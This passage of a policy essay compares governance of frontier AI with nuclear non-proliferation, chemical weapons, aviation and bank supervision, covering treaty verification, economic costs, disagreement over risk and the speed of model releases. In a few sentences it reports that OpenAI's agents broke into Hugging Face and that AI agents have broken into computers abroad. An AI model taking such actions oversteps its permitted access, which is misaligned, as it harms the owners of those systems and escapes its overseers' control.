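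The best reply is that companies are subject to national law, which Stalin's bomb programme was not. A court can fine OpenAI, and police with a warrant can search its offices. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. National law would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint US-Chinese technical office would compare some of those records with lists of chips.

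Nuclear safeguards already divide the work in a similar way. International inspectors handle verification, while national regulators oversee plant safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates this the clearest division of authority among the cases it examines.

Private ownership also makes it possible to price risk. Hatz describes research on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, caps what the operator owes and requires insurance. A similar law for AI would give insurers an incentive to inspect developers. The cap would weaken that incentive for the largest disasters, some of which no payment could make up for.

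Private industry also helped build the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, and Congress created a government monopoly only in 1946. Congress could do the same with frontier AI. That would give American officials more control but would probably make international inspection harder, because governments guard military secrets even more closely than companies guard commercial ones.

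Private ownership makes control easier for a government that wants it. In June 2026, for example, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Companies can still persuade their own governments not to exercise control. And, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists stresses, almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its weights are public.

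### Useful almost everywhere

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nearly everything else nuclear science offers, and the NPT promises help in getting it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is already used across most of the economy. In the Chatham House comment *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Afina and Lewis called AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because companies increasingly design it for mass use.

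Restraint could therefore be expensive. Wilkinson and colleagues cite one of the most conservative estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise productivity by around 0.5% over ten years. In an economy of $100 trillion, somewhat smaller than the world's, that would be worth roughly $500 billion a year by the end of the decade. If the gains built up evenly, a treaty that delayed them by one year would cost about $50 billion a year over that decade. Investors evidently expect much larger gains, given how much the largest cloud companies are spending. If the gains were ten times Acemoglu's estimate, the same delay would cost about $500 billion a year.

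Poorer countries could bear a large share of that burden. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading an open-weight model is often the only practical way to run advanced AI locally. Gomes expects that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. An AI treaty would need to offer these countries something as valuable as the NPT's promise of help with reactors.

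The line between peaceful and dangerous AI is also hard to draw. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. But a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine contains much of the information needed to help someone alter a virus, and no instrument can measure how dangerous that information is. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, partly because AI has a huge number of users and engineers can build it into many kinds of system.

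Defenders of limits can fairly reply that a cap on new training runs would leave existing models alone. Hospitals and banks could keep using the AI they have and would lose only future improvements. The usefulness of AI is therefore a strong argument against a broad ban but a weaker one against a cap at the frontier. It still has some force against a cap, because developers and armed forces care most about the next model.

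Governments can permit some uses of a technology and ban others, as they do with chemicals. Factories still make phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, because they need it for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits this but bans making it for use as a weapon, and large producers must declare their plants and accept inspections. It helps that inspectors can weigh phosgene. Hatz describes a proposal, drawn from the 1987 missile treaty, for AI developers to build permitted and restricted systems so that outsiders can tell them apart. For example, a company might keep detailed virology out of its general model and offer it only in a separate model for approved laboratories. This would be harder if the general model could infer the missing knowledge.

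AI Frontiers adds that governments don't regulate physics PhDs like weapons, even though more physicists also make it easier for a country to build a bomb. This comparison is weak because each physicist takes years to train, while a trained AI model can be copied many times very quickly.

AI Frontiers' better argument is that one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so having a slightly worse model matters less. It counts this against the nuclear comparison, but the difference could make an agreement on AI easier to reach. If a small secret lead is worth little, cheating brings little reward and inspectors can make a few mistakes without serious harm. Daley similarly thinks mutual monitoring makes sense if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If one of them did expect that, perhaps because superintelligence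 seemed near, the leader would have little reason to join.

### Arguing about the danger

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis accepted that AI was causing harm, especially to minorities and people in developing countries, but saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic or existential risk. By contrast, they wrote, the danger of nuclear weapons was known and measurable from early on, and they cited calculations that fewer than 100 of them could destroy the conditions for human life. They worried that talk of extinction was distracting from existing harms, and that rushing to control AI could itself do damage.

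Their objection is serious for anyone who wants a treaty. Governments won't pay for protection against a danger they don't believe in, and inspectors can't enforce a limit if nobody agrees on its purpose. Wilkinson and colleagues think the problem has grown, because trust in governments, the media and scientific institutions has fallen and the companies hold much of the evidence.

But even the bomb's effects were less clear after 1945 than people now assume. In November 1945, General Groves told American senators that doctors considered radiation a very pleasant way to die. Many people learned about fallout only in 1954, when an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until 1983. CISAC similarly criticizes people who compare AI with a sudden nuclear war for relying on an early Cold War idea of the danger and ignoring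 what researchers learned later. Still, nobody after Hiroshima doubted that one bomb could destroy a city, while governments have no comparable basic agreement about AI.

Agreement about the danger also helped less in 1946 than the critics imply, since it made Washington and Moscow each want the bomb more. By contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The precaution was affordable because substitutes were within reach. These cases suggest that doubts about the danger matter most when a rule requires large sacrifices.

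Even a government sceptical of the risks could agree to report serious incidents, since it should expect to file very few reports. If incidents are more common than it expected, it will learn that from the reports.

The evidence has also changed since 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and models from other companies behaved in similar ways in tests. This makes a loss of control more plausible, though none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Chatham House's publications have changed too. Wilkinson and colleagues take a loss of control seriously and cite the response to Chernobyl as a useful precedent. Different researchers wrote the two papers, and Chatham House does not take positions of its own, so the change is not simply a reversal by the institute. One of Afina and Lewis's recommendations was an international body modelled on the UN's climate science panel, and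 the UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI that roughly matches it.

### Months against years

Diplomats negotiated the NPT from 1965 to 1968, and it took effect in 1970. If a leading AI company releases a major new model every four months, it will release 15 in five years, and a treaty written around the first could be useless by the time the last comes out. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads, and concludes that regulators must work at "software speed".

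An AI ability can spread quickly as its price falls. According to figures in Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If governments agreed to limit an ability while only a few companies could afford it, it might be on sale everywhere before their treaty took effect.

Treaties don't have to fix the details, however. ICAO keeps its technical standards in annexes that it can amend without reopening the Chicago Convention. Afina and Lewis favoured the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that revises the world's radio rules at conferences held every three or four years. Nine to twelve new models could come out between conferences. The Montreal Protocol is faster. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of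 them six months later, including those that voted against it. Only one or two models would appear in that time. But the United States and China seem very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.

A rule can also last longer if it says what a developer must do without naming particular models. For example, a requirement to test every new model before the developer's own staff use it would apply to systems that nobody has designed yet. Afina and Lewis recommend the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example for AI regulation, and so does AI Frontiers. The FDA's best-known power is approving drugs for sale, but an equivalent approval for AI would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The FDA's rules on experiments fit better. A drug company must apply to the FDA before trying a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.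 An AI regulator could work to a similar deadline if it had enough expert staff.

Technical progress may also upset an agreement after both sides have accepted it. Daley points out that better AI will help inspectors find signs of cheating in a company's records, but also work out secrets the records were not supposed to reveal. A government that agrees to share its logs in 2027 might regret it in 2029. He cites the test-ban talks of early 1963 as a warning. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific calculations, and better seismographs alone would not have settled the disagreement.

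Some of the delay is avoidable. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) recommends doing the technical work and starting expert exchanges on verification now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Negotiators could then spend less time arguing over definitions, which Panda calls both annoying and critical. This would shorten the time between a political decision and a working inspection system. Such preparation would not help much if AI systems began to automate AI research and models improved within weeks, because governments would still need time to decide.

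### What people propose after choosing a precedent

People who start from nuclear weapons tend to propose bans and inspectors. Those who start from aviation suggest certificates and crash investigators, and those who start from banking want national supervisors to coordinate. The precedent may shape the policy, but people may also choose the precedent that fits the danger they already had in mind. Hatz observes that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while the EU's AI Act borrows from product-safety law.

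People can draw on nuclear history to argue for a crash AI programme as well as for a treaty, like that of 1968, that keeps the technology to a few countries. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI, and the following year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Hatz reports that other strategists have adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals would threaten to attack the data centres needed for superintelligence, to deter one another from trying to use it to dominate.

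Rinaldi (2026), in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*, considers non-proliferation a poor model for AI, whether or not the two technologies are alike, because it never removed the danger of nuclear war. Events of the past year support him. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February without a successor, and the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference. Defenders of non-proliferation can answer that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Rinaldi would settle for more openness about who is building AI, what it can do and when it puts people at risk.

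Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds, arguing that it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make bold proposals respectable. None of these uses requires AI to be much like nuclear technology. Daley similarly borrows the methods of arms control without assuming that AI rivalry works like nuclear rivalry. These are sensible uses, but they don't establish that nuclear history is the best place to look. Hatz's review included only works that drew on nuclear history, so it can't show whether studies of banking or medicine would have been more instructive.

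Bank supervision deserves more attention than it gets in these debates, because supervisors routinely handle secrets. They read banks' confidential accounts, and those overseeing the largest banks compare findings with their foreign counterparts in supervisory colleges. American and Chinese officials both sit on the Basel Committee. A similar system for AI might place permanent staff inside each major developer and let national supervisors share warnings without sharing model weights.

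Supervisors can still be too slow. Federal Reserve staff found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time. The authorities protected its depositors afterwards, but the damage from the worst AI risks might be impossible to repair.

### Different risks, different models

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI with nuclear technology only on risk, because the possible consequences are similar even though the physics is not. It looks at transformation and continuity separately. Chakravorti (2026) goes further in *Foreign Policy* and would rather compare AI with nuclear weapons than with electrification. The first approach seems better because AI poses several risks that have little in common.

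A national regulator can test and withdraw a faulty medical model, much as it would a faulty drug. If thousands of banks depend on one AI provider, the problem is similar to a bank being too big to fail, and financial supervisors have relevant experience. When AI agents accidentally break into computers abroad, the most useful precedent is the independent investigation of air crashes. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, controls are needed on access and on laboratory supplies, much like exporters' controls on nuclear equipment. The case for nuclear-style permission and inspection is strongest for a system that its developers might be unable to stop, because nobody could count on learning from the first accident.

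One frontier model could pose all of these risks at once. Five regulators might then examine the same company, each assuming that another was watching the worst danger. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue largely because of financial bets by a unit that state insurance regulators did not supervise. The federal regulator responsible for the whole group failed to stop the bets in time. Several researchers in Hatz's review expect AI to end up under a similar patchwork of overlapping institutions. A single body that tested each frontier model and passed its findings to the specialist regulators would make it less likely that they all missed a danger, but it would need the access that companies and governments are most reluctant to give.

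Regulating an irreversible risk too leniently would be the worst mistake, because nobody could correct it later. But regulating too strictly can also lead to deaths. After Germany closed its reactors, coal plants supplied part of the missing electricity, and the extra air pollution probably killed people. Applying nuclear-style rules to every medical or scientific use of AI could do similar harm by delaying treatments, and the patients who died waiting would be much harder to identify than the victims of an accident.
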